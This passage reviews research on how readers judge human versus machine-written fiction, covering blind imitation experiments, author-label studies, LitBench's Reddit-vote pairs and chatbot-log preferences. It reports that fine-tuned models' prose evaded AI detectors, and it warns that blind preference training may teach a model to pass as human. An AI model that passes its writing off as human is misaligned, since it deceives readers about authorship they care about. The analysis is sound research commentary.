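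The percentages differ because the two papers count preferences differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon decide each pair by a majority vote of three experts, so a two-to-one split counts as a full win. This turns 72.7% of individual choices into 82.7% of pairs. The 72.7% figure better indicates what a single trained reader would choose.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and general readers after fine-tuning and concluded that the gap had shrunk. A larger sample, with 516 general readers instead of 131, did show a clear difference. General readers chose the fine-tuned text for quality 70% of the time, and trained writers chose it 58% of the time. Both groups chose the machine's text more often after fine-tuning than before.

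The 2026 paper mainly adds an account of the reasons judges gave. General readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and referred more often to the narrator's point of view, particular images and whether the tone felt earned.

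These differences help explain the results for prompted text. Fluency and clarity are among chatbots' main strengths, and the quality question included fluency and coherence. A general reader who took that wording literally had good reason to choose the smoother text. But the trained writers saw the same question, so the wording can't explain the gap between the groups.

### What fine-tuning changed

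The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Trained writers preferred its excerpts to human writing for quality 19% of the time when it was only prompted and 58% of the time after fine-tuning. Among general readers, the figure rose only from 62% to 70%. The prompted excerpts covered all 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30, but win rates also rose in author-by-author comparisons. With both groups of readers pooled, the median increase was 13 percentage points for quality and 34 for style.

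One of the paper's examples shows what changed for the trained writers. It imitates a passage by Tony Tulathimutte in which a man named Kant comes out to everyone he knows by email and finds the replies anticlimactic. All three judges preferred the human version to the one GPT-4o wrote when prompted. Two of them objected to a simile comparing Kant's life to overcooked spaghetti, and two to the ending, which explained the meaning of the events.

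Three judges then compared the same human version with the fine-tuned model's excerpt, and all three preferred the model's. They praised its humor, its internet slang and its narrative voice, which one judge called "much more idiosyncratic" than the human writer's. By comparison, the human version seemed distant and plain.

Readers can still prefer one excerpt for its closeness to an author's style and another for its quality. In the comparisons for Kazuo Ishiguro, they chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 94% of the time for style but 49% for quality. For Tulathimutte, they chose the model's excerpt 18% of the time for style but 56% for quality. Each figure rests on 72 judgements, mostly by general readers, of a single machine excerpt, so another excerpt from the same model might do much better or worse.

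The machine's win rate did not detectably depend on the amount of training text, which ranged from 0.9 million tokens for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for the same number of words at the rate the study paid its writers. The $81 does not cover the work of turning the raw text into a book.

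Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for software to identify as machine-written. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts (3%), and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

### Clichés and the detection penalty

Chakrabarty and colleagues used the detector Pangram, which scores each text from 0 to 1, to investigate why trained writers disliked prompted text. In comparisons involving prompted machine text, moving from 0 to 1 lowered by 2.01 the log odds that a trained writer would choose an excerpt for quality. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this drop, called the detection penalty, passes through measurable features of the prose.

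The first step of the analysis predicts the detector's score from features such as cliché density, variation in sentence length and the proportions of different parts of speech. The second adds the useful features to the model that predicts readers' choices. If clichés raise the detector's score and also put readers off, this model attributes part of the penalty on the score to the clichés.

To measure cliché density, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the lists, and they kept only the phrases both accepted as clichés. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to these phrases. It accounted for 16.4% of the detection penalty before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterward, a share too small to distinguish from zero.

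The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removes the marks of machine prose rather than hiding them. The judges' comments make this plausible, but the mediation analysis adds less support than it seems to. Pangram scored nearly all human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all prompted ones close to 1, so its score is almost the same as a label for who wrote the text. The penalty of 2.01 is almost identical to the 2.02 by which trained writers favored human over machine excerpts in the main regression, so it measures the same preference again without explaining it.

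Cliché density is more informative because it varies among texts of the same origin, but it explains only about a sixth of the penalty. Three stylistic features together explain 25.4%, leaving roughly three-quarters to factors that nobody measured. As with the pronouns in the comparison with German students, nobody tested the effect directly by editing the texts.

The figure for fine-tuned text is even harder to interpret. Only one fine-tuned excerpt scored high enough to be flagged, so there is very little data on how readers respond to high scores. The estimated effect of the score changes from a penalty to a slight advantage. At a score of 0.9, the model predicts that trained writers choose an excerpt anywhere from 37% to 89% of the time. Because the effect is so uncertain, the 1.3% share can't show that the penalty has gone.

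The two conditions also differed in editing. Fine-tuned models sometimes made grammatical mistakes or contradicted themselves, so the researchers had ordinary GPT-4o correct the grammar, spelling, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the models' excerpts. They also regenerated excerpts that left out required content or copied an original passage. They describe no such editing of the human texts, and the human version of the Tulathimutte passage still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". Copy-editing probably doesn't explain why readers found the voice of the machine texts more distinctive, but it could matter for a result as close as the trained writers' 58%.

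### What the writers thought of their own choices

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred the machine's text to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the machine's text to another person's. The writers learned during the interviews that a machine had written the winning texts.

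Many writers were upset. One had thought she could recognize machine writing and was "pretty horrified". Another, who had imitated Roxane Gay, an author she admires, began to doubt her own grasp of language. The selection of pairs probably made these reactions stronger, because the writers saw 15 pairs in a row in which the human text had lost. As a group, they had chosen the human text in most comparisons with prompted models.

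Some of the writers also questioned the standards they had applied. One said she had been looking mainly for "readability" and might have chosen what was easier to read over what was more unusual. If that is common, judges who choose quickly between short excerpts prefer different writing than they would on reflection, and a model trained on their choices would learn the quick preference. But the writers reconsidered only after learning that a machine wrote the text, and one said that "you want to always be picking the person." The interviews therefore can't show whether the writers were rethinking the prose or reacting to its source.

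Others placed the value of writing outside the finished text, describing writing as a way of seeing or thinking, or as contact with another mind. A blind comparison can't measure either of these.

### From imitations to stories

The experiment tests imitation. Judges compared the machine's writing with imitations by early-career writers rather than with the original authors' passages, which they might have recognized. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that trained writers may not be especially good at mimicry, and that payment may not bring out their best work. One writer told them of treating the task, on some level, as labor done for money. So the results don't show that readers would prefer the fine-tuned models' writing to Atwood's or Ishiguro's, or to these 28 writers' own stories.

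The fine-tuned models also had far more preparation. On average, their training used 583 times as many tokens as the prompt did. They were trained on the same task as the test, turning a summary into a passage by a named author, with the author's own passage as the answer each time. The writers had 20 sample passages and their memory of an author they were allowed to choose. The comparison is a fair test of whether such a model can compete with a human imitator, but it is weaker evidence of either's general writing ability.

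Both sides also received a detailed summary of a passage by an acclaimed author, including the events, the characters and often the emotional turn at the end. Kant's email, his disappointment and the name he gives to the aimless period that follows all came from Tulathimutte. Neither side had to think of a situation worth writing about or decide how to end it. The comparison therefore didn't test much of what experts found missing from machine stories in the 2023 Torrance study, where endings and subtext were among the weakest points.

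Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that the task still requires originality, because the same content can become very different literature depending on word choice, syntax and narrative framing. That is a fair defense of the excerpts as writing, but the excerpts still aren't evidence about plot, and the two researchers say that conclusions about long texts can't be drawn from them. They defend the short format by arguing that a writer must sustain the same voice and quality in a longer work. Sustaining them is a separate skill, however, and a striking voice that wins a comparison over 400 words might tire readers over 4,000.

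The three models are also old, dating from 2024, and several generations have since replaced them. Chakrabarty and colleagues said in the earlier version of their paper that the results would hold for later models, because different models' outputs are similar and had not improved over time. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Trained writers chose Claude more than twice as often as the other two prompted models, so the choice of model clearly mattered even within one generation.

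The closest to a repeat with a newer model is a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in *The New York Times* in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages and 54% preferred the machine's, which they count as independent confirmation of their findings. According to the blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own versions of passages by famous writers, and readers chose between the original and the machine's version in five pairs. Readers split evenly on the pair based on Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*.

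The 54% is close to the 57% of general readers' choices that went to prompted models in the experiment, but it confirms that result only weakly. The huge number of readers reduces chance variation in their choices, but they judged only five pairs, and another five might have given a different result. The model also worked from the complete human passage, which helps even more than a summary. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" whose results people wildly over-interpret. But he doubts anyone would dispute that most people have trouble identifying well-prompted machine writing and probably think it reads better.

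## Experiments that change what readers are told about the author

Readers usually know, or think they know, who wrote a text, but in blind comparisons they aren't told. To find out how much readers' beliefs about the author matter, researchers give different readers the same story with different claims about who wrote it, some of them false.

### The crossed design

The most informative of these experiments vary two things independently: who actually wrote the story, and whom the researchers name as its author. This makes four groups of readers. Suppose they give the following average ratings on a seven-point scale (the numbers are invented):

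| | Told a person wrote it | Told a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Story by a person | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Story by a machine | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Under the same label, the machine's stories score 0.3 points higher than the human-written ones (within each column). Labeling the same stories as human-written raises their score by 0.2 points (within each row). In a study that used only truthful labels, these two effects would nearly cancel. The study would compare 4.6 with 4.7 and might conclude that the source hardly matters.

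Many label studies use only one row of this table. They show everyone machine-written texts and vary the label. This design measures the label's effect, but not how machine writing compares with human writing.

### The Villanova experiments

*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) used all four groups. In the main experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote three on similar themes. The researchers told half of the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had.

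Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the machine's stories 6% higher than human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for absorption. Labelling a story as human-written raised its ratings by about 3%. The highest ratings went to machine stories with a human label, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*. If the two effects add up, the machine's stories would still lead by about 3% for quality and 5% for absorption when all stories were labelled truthfully.

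Three stories per source is a small sample, however, and having many readers doesn't make up for that, just as it didn't for the five pairs in the *New York Times* quiz. Even if the machine were exactly as good as the human writers, it would win all three matched pairs one time in eight. This matters less for the label effect, because the same six stories appeared under both labels and differences in their quality cancel out. The 3% figure is therefore probably more reliable, though it is smaller.

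In two later experiments, 905 other adults read stories of both kinds and guessed who had written them. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, and Sears and Weisberg conclude that readers can't tell the sources apart. If random guessing would get half the answers right, 39% is worse than chance, which could happen if readers tend to credit a person with whichever story they like better. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did better, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction did not.

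### Sixteen experiments on the label

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) tested the effect of the label alone in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In most of them, people read a short text by ChatGPT after being told that its author was either an AI or "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The supposed human author was usually an unknown amateur, so a famous name can't explain the difference.

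The researchers spent much of the series trying to change the size of this penalty. As their *Online Appendix* describes, they first varied the texts, expecting readers to mind machine authorship more when the writing seemed more human. They compared first-person with third-person narration, poems with prose, emotional with neutral texts, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. Some of these changes affected the penalty in one experiment, but none did so consistently. For example, the penalty in creativity and enjoyment ratings was smaller in one experiment when the characters were aliens, but this difference disappeared in a follow-up with 3,510 participants.

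Changing how people approached the text did not reduce the penalty either. It was about the same whether participants judged artistry or objective quality and coherence, and it persisted when they first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but two attempts to repeat this result failed. Readers marked down texts they believed a person had written with the help of AI about as much as texts they attributed to AI alone.

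Readers penalize good human writing too if they believe that AI was involved. The last experiment used five human stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, to test whether the label mattered only because ChatGPT's texts were weak and it drew attention to their faults. An AI label lowered the human stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label naming a person who had used AI lowered it by 0.390.

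It is less clear whether the penalty affects what people choose to read. In one experiment, the label had no detectable effect on participants' willingness to give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. But the stake was tiny, and the label also had no clear effect on appeal in this experiment unless the researchers gave the AI human traits.

Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived authenticity. The AI label lowered perceived authenticity every time they measured it, and when they controlled for it, the label's remaining effect on evaluations was not significant. In several experiments, though, controlling for ratings of effort, liking of the author or the author's understanding of feelings had the same result. People who learn that a machine wrote a text may lower all these ratings together, so the analysis can't establish which of them causes the penalty.

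In a smaller experiment, *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no reliable effect of the label. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author. The average with Claude's name was about 4% lower than with a human's, which is close to the penalty in the larger series. The sample was too small to detect a difference of that size, so the result is compatible with either a small penalty or none.

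The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes writing it and that Claude had spent 6. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label than one with a human label, while readers who liked AI were equally willing to recommend either. An average penalty of a few percent may therefore combine readers who care a great deal about the label with readers who don't care at all.

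### Is the label's effect larger than the text's?

Chu and Liu (2024), in the *Journal of Communication*, reported an early comparison of the two effects. They took stories from published studies, had ChatGPT write its own versions from descriptions, and varied the labels in three experiments. They wrote in The Conversation that over 2,000 people took part. An AI label made readers less absorbed in the story and more inclined to argue with it in their heads. This happened even when a person had written the story, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

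The effect of the text was less consistent. ChatGPT's versions were less absorbing than the human ones in one experiment and about equally absorbing in the other two. They also provoked less arguing in two of the three experiments.

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. In pairwise comparisons, 556 people chose the passage that better matched a named style, such as Cockney. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without author labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

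The Bradley–Terry model puts both effects on one scale. Let *t* be the amount that GPT-4's text adds to the log odds of winning, and let *ℓ* be the amount that having the human label adds. Correct labels work against GPT-4's text and swapped labels work for it, so

$$t-\ell=\ln\frac{0.478}{0.522}\approx-0.09,\qquad t+\ell=\ln\frac{0.615}{0.385}\approx0.47$$

Solving these gives *t* ≈ 0.19 and *ℓ* ≈ 0.28, so the label's effect is about one and a half times the text's. With *t* at 0.19, GPT-4 should win 55% of comparisons without labels, which is almost exactly what happened. However, 47.8% is not reliably different from an even split, so the experiment doesn't establish that the label has a larger effect than the text. The human label also named Queneau and his translator, and some of its effect may come from their prestige.

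In the Villanova experiment, by contrast, the text mattered two to three times as much as the label. This ratio depends heavily on the researchers' choice of texts. If the human texts had been *New Yorker* stories, as in the 2023 Torrance study, the text would probably have had a large effect in favor of the human writers. The label effect is more predictable, since it was usually modest and favored human authorship in most of these experiments.

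An effect of this size can still change the outcome when preferences are nearly even. In the blind imitation experiment, general readers chose text from prompted models over human text 57% of the time. If truthful labels lowered the log odds of choosing the model's text by 0.28, as they did with Queneau's exercises, that share would fall to 50%, while the 70% that fine-tuned models achieved would fall to about 64%.

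### What readers assume when there is no label

Readers still have beliefs about the author when the label is removed. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures and then named their favorite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to attribute a picture to a person if it was their favorite, after allowing for their general tendency to answer "human" and for how human the picture looked to others. This was equally true of human-made and AI-made favorites.

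They found the same pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry data. In one part of that experiment, 230 people rated ten poems without learning who had written them, then guessed whether each was by a person. Each additional point for quality, on a seven-point scale, went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance that the reader attributed the poem to a person.

There are at least two explanations. Readers may enjoy a poem more because they assume a person wrote it, or they may infer a human author because they enjoy the poem. If the first explanation is right, blind ratings already contain a label effect, based on readers' guesses instead of information from the researchers. Chen and colleagues say their data can't fully separate the two. The poetry readers rated the poems before guessing who wrote them, but they may have formed an opinion about the author while reading.

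### Whether authorship belongs to preference

These results support two views of blind testing. One is that the label penalty is a bias that blind tests rightly remove. Whether a passage sounds Cockney doesn't depend on who wrote it, yet Haverals and Martin's readers changed their answers with the label. Readers also liked the prize-winning stories less because they were told something false about the stories' origin. Il Foglio goes further and calls the idea that a story gains value from the life and work behind it "an aesthetic prejudice".

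On the other view, authorship is part of what readers value, and a blind test measures only the rest. Someone may be touched by a letter of condolence and then learn that the sender mails the same letter to everyone. The words are just as well chosen, but the reader has good reason to care less about them. Some of the writers who had judged imitations blind made a related point in their interviews, describing writing as contact with another mind.

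Haverals and Martin review research suggesting that readers work out what an author meant as they read, and interpret the text accordingly. If so, the label may change how readers understand a text as well as how highly they rate it. They also note that some literary theorists, most famously Roland Barthes, have held that the author should be irrelevant to interpretation.

Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art in Chen and colleagues' data, 47% picked an AI-made picture as their favorite, and 80% of those believed a person had made it. Someone who considers the label penalty a bias can say that these people showed their real taste when they weren't told the source. But if authorship matters, as others think, these people were mistaken about something they care about, and their choice doesn't show what they would want if they knew.

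The 16 experiments by Raj and colleagues count against the idea that readers value the human experience behind a story. If they did, they should mind AI more in a first-person or emotional text than in a story about robots, and less when a person did part of the writing. Raj and colleagues looked for these differences and found none that held up, which fits a general dislike of AI better than a considered interest in where a story comes from. But an anonymous "participant in a prior study" gives readers little to care about. The penalty might be larger, and depend more on the kind of text and how much of it a person wrote, if the author were a novelist whose books they had followed for years.

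Whether a rating that changes with the author's name is an error depends on what the judges were asked. The change looks like an error if they were asked how well a passage imitates a style or how well a plot is built. It is harder to call it an error if they were asked how much they enjoyed a story, because a reader who enjoys it less after learning that a machine wrote it is reporting that enjoyment correctly. Readers can also have reasons unrelated to the prose for buying only human-written books. Publishers already treat authorship as important, and Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost deals or had books withdrawn over accusations of AI use.

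### What this means for training on blind judgements

For much preference training, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because judges often compare two texts by machines. Let a text's score be *q* + *a*, where *q* is what readers think of the words and *a* is what they add or subtract for the author. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores:

$$(q_A+a)-(q_B+a)=q_A-q_B$$

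When a machine wrote both texts, telling the judges so doesn't change which one they prefer, as long as the label lowers their rating of every text by the same amount.

The effect of author labels doesn't cancel when one text is by a person and the other by a machine, as in parts of the Writing Quality Benchmark. If the penalty for machine authorship is a bias, developers should hide authorship from the judges in such comparisons. A reward model usually sees only the text, so if the judges also saw labels, it could fit their penalty only through features of the prose. It might learn to mark down any phrase that is common in machine writing, including good ones. Automatic judges would also need to work without labels. When Haverals and Martin gave their pairs to 13 language models, the models chose GPT-4's passage 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a much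 larger change than among people.

If authorship is part of preference, blind data is still useful for learning about the words, but it overstates how much people will like a story they know a machine wrote. Better prose can raise *q* without changing readers' response to machine authorship itself. If judges prefer texts they think a human wrote, blind training may also teach the model to pass for human, and part of its score would then be approval that readers would withdraw if they knew the source.

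Developers who take this view could tell judges that a machine wrote both texts. Judges would then know what users know when they ask a chatbot for a story. Their judgements might also show that the label lowers readers' opinions of some texts more than others. For instance, readers might accept a fairy tale from a machine but object to a first-person account of a childhood it never had.

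## Preferences inferred from upvotes, votes and use

People also show preferences outside experiments, when they upvote a story on a forum, ask a chatbot for another version or buy a book. Researchers can collect far more of these choices than they could pay participants to make. Spangher and colleagues assembled 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction, jokes and mathematics. By comparison, the experiment on imitations of 50 authors produced 10,920 judgements.

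People who vote on a forum chose to read there and don't have to justify their votes. Spangher and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who know they are being watched tend to report only the preferences they can put into words. Forum votes seem to reflect more than these preferences. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, where guessing would score 50%. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, a model that used only criteria stated in words scored about 67%, while one trained on the stories themselves scored 79%. There was no such gap for best-of lists chosen by experts.

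Researchers lose control over everything else that affects a vote, such as the time of day when someone posted the story. When Spangher and colleagues corrected for such features, the model's accuracy fell from 79% towards 73%, so about a fifth of its advantage over guessing came from signals that had nothing to do with the writing. Topic also affects votes. *StoryER* (2022), an earlier attempt to learn from the same forum's votes, notes that fantastical stories typically get more upvotes, so it only compares stories on the same topic. *The Language of Approval* (2025) treats a Reddit score, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, as a sign of the community's approval rather than a guarantee of quality.

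### How LitBench turns upvotes into pairs

r/WritingPrompts has 18.9 million subscribers. Some of them post ideas for stories, others reply with a story, and readers vote on the replies. Fein and colleagues used these votes to build LitBench, a collection of story pairs in which one reply to an idea was clearly more popular than another.

A hypothetical pair of stories shows how their filters work. Story A is posted at 9 a.m., is 450 words long and gets 120 upvotes. Story B, a response to the same idea, is posted at noon, is 700 words long and gets 180 upvotes.

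Fein and colleagues first filtered individual stories. They dropped any with fewer than 10 upvotes, because small counts are noisy, and any with fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). Stories A and B pass these filters.

Next, the more popular story must lead by at least 25% of its own upvotes. B leads by 60, which is 33% of 180, so the pair passes. If A had 140 upvotes, B's lead would be only 22%, and the pair would fail. A story with 10 upvotes can be the loser only in a pair where the other story has at least 14.

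The researchers keep a pair only if the more popular story was posted later, because an earlier story has more time to collect votes and can win without being better. B was posted three hours after A and still won, so they keep the pair. If B had been posted first, they would discard the pair, since B's lead might come from its head start.

The last filter deals with length. In the remaining pairs, the preferred story was the longer one 65.25% of the time, so a model could have scored about 65% just by picking the longer story. Fein and colleagues sorted these pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then removed pairs until winners were longer by a given amount as often as they were shorter by that amount. For example, if the winner was about 250 words longer in 300 pairs and about 250 words shorter in only 200, they would remove 100 of the 300. B is 250 words longer than A, so the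 A–B pair might be one of those removed. This step must have removed at least 30% of these pairs, because only 34.75% had a winner that wasn't longer, and each of those can balance only one other pair.

This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training. The test stories date from January 2023 or later and average 550 words. The training stories are all older, so no story appears in both sets.

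The filters can't remove all the noise. Many of the losing stories have close to 10 upvotes, and some of the winning stories have only a few more. If readers liked two stories equally and the stories had 24 upvotes between them, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen by chance more than half the time, whereas a split of 180 to 120 almost never would. The rule about posting times is also imperfect, because a later story may appear just as the discussion attracts a crowd. Voters can also influence each other. Spangher and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged the same works differently depending on what they saw of others' choices.

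Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what kind of story wins. Winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, as in a story about a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losers tended to be dry or confusing, such as a science-fiction story with too many characters to follow, but they didn't typically have bad grammar. These are reasonable standards for a short story read while browsing a forum, but there are others. The researchers note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

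### What models learn from the pairs

Fein and colleagues first tested LLM judges, showing each judge every pair of stories in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, picking the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 picked it 70% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so only 58% of the time.

Training on the pairs greatly improved accuracy. A reward model built from a Llama model of the same size reached 78%, as did a generative reward model, which gives its verdict as text. Generative reward models trained to write out their reasoning before the verdict reached only 72%, though other studies have found mixed results on whether reasoning hurts accuracy.

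More data did not make up for weaker filtering. A one-billion-parameter Llama model leveled off at 65% accuracy when trained on 395,000 pairs filtered only by minimum upvotes and by the gap between the stories. It leveled off at 70% when trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the posting-time rule but were not balanced for length, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

This comparison somewhat favors the filtered data, because the test pairs went through the same filters. A model that prefers long stories will do badly on a test where the shorter story wins half the time. The result shows that filtering helps a model predict the winners in this test. Finding out whether it also helps a model predict what readers like would require new readers.

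Fein and colleagues recruited 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain to test their reward model on LLM-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowd-workers compared each pair. They chose the story it had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the LLM judges on Reddit stories, did no better than chance on these pairs.

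The 57% is not directly comparable to the 78% on Reddit pairs, because an upvote total pools many readers, while the 57% counts individual choices, which are noisier. Still, the pairs behind the 57% should have been easy, since each set the top-scoring story out of 64 against the bottom-scoring one. We would expect a wider margin if the reward model reliably predicted what readers like in machine-written fiction. The check therefore gives only weak support to the claim that taste learned from Reddit carries over to machine-written stories.

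### From Reddit stories to machine stories

The weakness matters because the stories in LitBench were all written by people on one Reddit forum, while researchers mostly use its reward models to score machine-written stories. Machine-written stories may differ from each other in ways that Reddit stories rarely do, and a reward model can't learn how readers feel about those differences from the forum's votes.

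In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to stop echoing users' opinions and tested whether this also made them more creative. LitBench's preference model chose the retrained model's stories over the original's 88.2% of the time for Llama and 70.45% of the time for Qwen.

The same retraining raised Llama's score only from 40.2 to 42.0 on Creative Writing v3, a benchmark scored by a commercial language model. Another version of the training scored slightly higher, at 42.6, but won only 68.75% of the LitBench comparisons. The two measures rank the versions differently, and no readers took part in either. The 88% win rate also doesn't show how much better the stories are, because a reward model that scores one model's habits slightly higher would pick that model's stories nearly every time.

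Some of Fein and colleagues' instructions for LLM judges asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which makes sense for LitBench because upvotes determine its correct answers. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), a paper about efficient reasoning, uses the same question to judge creative writing in general. A model can score well on it by writing twists and jokes that appeal to Reddit users, even though its stories won't be posted there.

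### What people ask chatbots to write

Upvotes come from people reading what others chose to write, while chatbot logs contain requests from people who can ask for any story they like. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for letting their conversations be published.

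A language model classified each conversation by whether the user had asked for fiction, based on the first three exchanges. Fiction included role-play and "what if" questions about existing characters. In a sample of 300 conversations that the researchers also labeled by hand, 97% of the conversations the model marked as fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of all the fiction conversations. By this count, 195,271 conversations, or 34%, involved fiction. About half of these were fan fiction, and 27% were sexually explicit.

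Two percent of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that there were about 10,000 users, so this group has at most about 200 people. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% of all conversations to 7.1%, which is closer to what a typical user wanted from the chatbot.

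Heavy users mostly repeated their own requests. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of a user's opening requests repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. The figure was 69% for the top 2% of users and 85% for the ten most prolific. Gupta and colleagues call the most extreme cases "infinite story demanders". One of them started nearly the same piece of video game fan fiction thousands of times over several months and got a slightly different ending each time.

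Another user spent a couple of weeks on a time-travel story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, asking for dozens of versions. One 182-word request specified her job, her mother's school, the murderer and the purchase of a scarf, but left the dialogue to the model. GPT-3.5 replied with 679 words in which Meredith's heart "skipped a beat" and her voice quivered.

The professionals who edited machine prose in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* would probably have cut both phrases. This user came back for more, which is good evidence that they wanted the story but very little evidence that they admired it. People can want a story because it has their favorite characters, ends the way they hoped or is available at midnight, without thinking it well written. Gupta and colleagues describe a reader of a long fan-fiction serial who fed each chapter to ChatGPT to get a version of the next one.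 The reader presumably liked the author's chapters, but didn't want to wait two weeks for each new one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a machine's story by how well it fits the request. Most tests of creativity penalize predictability, but people who ask for romance or erotica often want it. The writer Ted Chiang has objected that someone who types a prompt makes very few of the choices that go into a work of art. Judging from the logs, some readers seem to care mainly about the large choices, such as who falls in love with whom, and are happy to leave the sentences to a machine. If so, training a model to write better sentences would do little for these readers, even if a panel of trained writers preferred the results.

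Unlike an upvote, the same action in the logs can mean opposite things. Someone who asks for a story again may have disliked the first version or enjoyed it enough to want another. Gupta and colleagues found signs of both. The user with thousands of near-identical requests often restarted the story several times and then added part of the model's last reply to the request, which suggests that they were finally happy with that version. A developer who treated every repeated request as a complaint would train the model to avoid stories that some users enjoy.

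Counting conversations would also let about 200 people largely determine what the model learns, and their tastes may be unusual. The chatbot was free and needed no account, so it may have attracted people who wanted material they couldn't get elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues mention evidence that heavy users account for a larger share of these logs than of a random sample from Microsoft's Copilot. The models were also much weaker than current ones, with replies averaging 385 words. People who can now get a much longer story from one request may behave differently.

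### Public votes on creative writing

Public voting sites come closer to an experiment. On LM Arena, now called Arena, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, which describes the site's coding category. Voters know what they wanted because they wrote the request. They also know that machines wrote both answers, so any penalty for machine authorship should cancel out.

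Arena's (2026) creative-writing ranking covered 425 models and 1,508,322 votes on 22 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521 and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,518 each. The top 15 models all came from Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Arena's points use a different scale from the scores in the earlier examples, with 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. For a lead of *d* points, the expected win rate is

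$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

By this formula, Claude Fable 5.2 would beat Gemini 4 Argon in 50.6% of comparisons. It would beat the model in 15th place, 43 points behind, 56% of the time. It would beat Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,266 points, 82% of the time.

The order at the top is also uncertain. In Arena's table of 3 March 2026, the leading model had 1,487 points with a margin of error of 18, and its true rank could have been from first to eighth. A four-point lead is well within margins of that size.

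The ranking shows how far models have advanced since the studies that compared them with people. In one comparison, trained writers preferred imitations written by people to prompted excerpts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 2024 versions of those models now rank between 165th and 241st. But Arena never includes human writing, so its votes can't show whether newer models would beat people.

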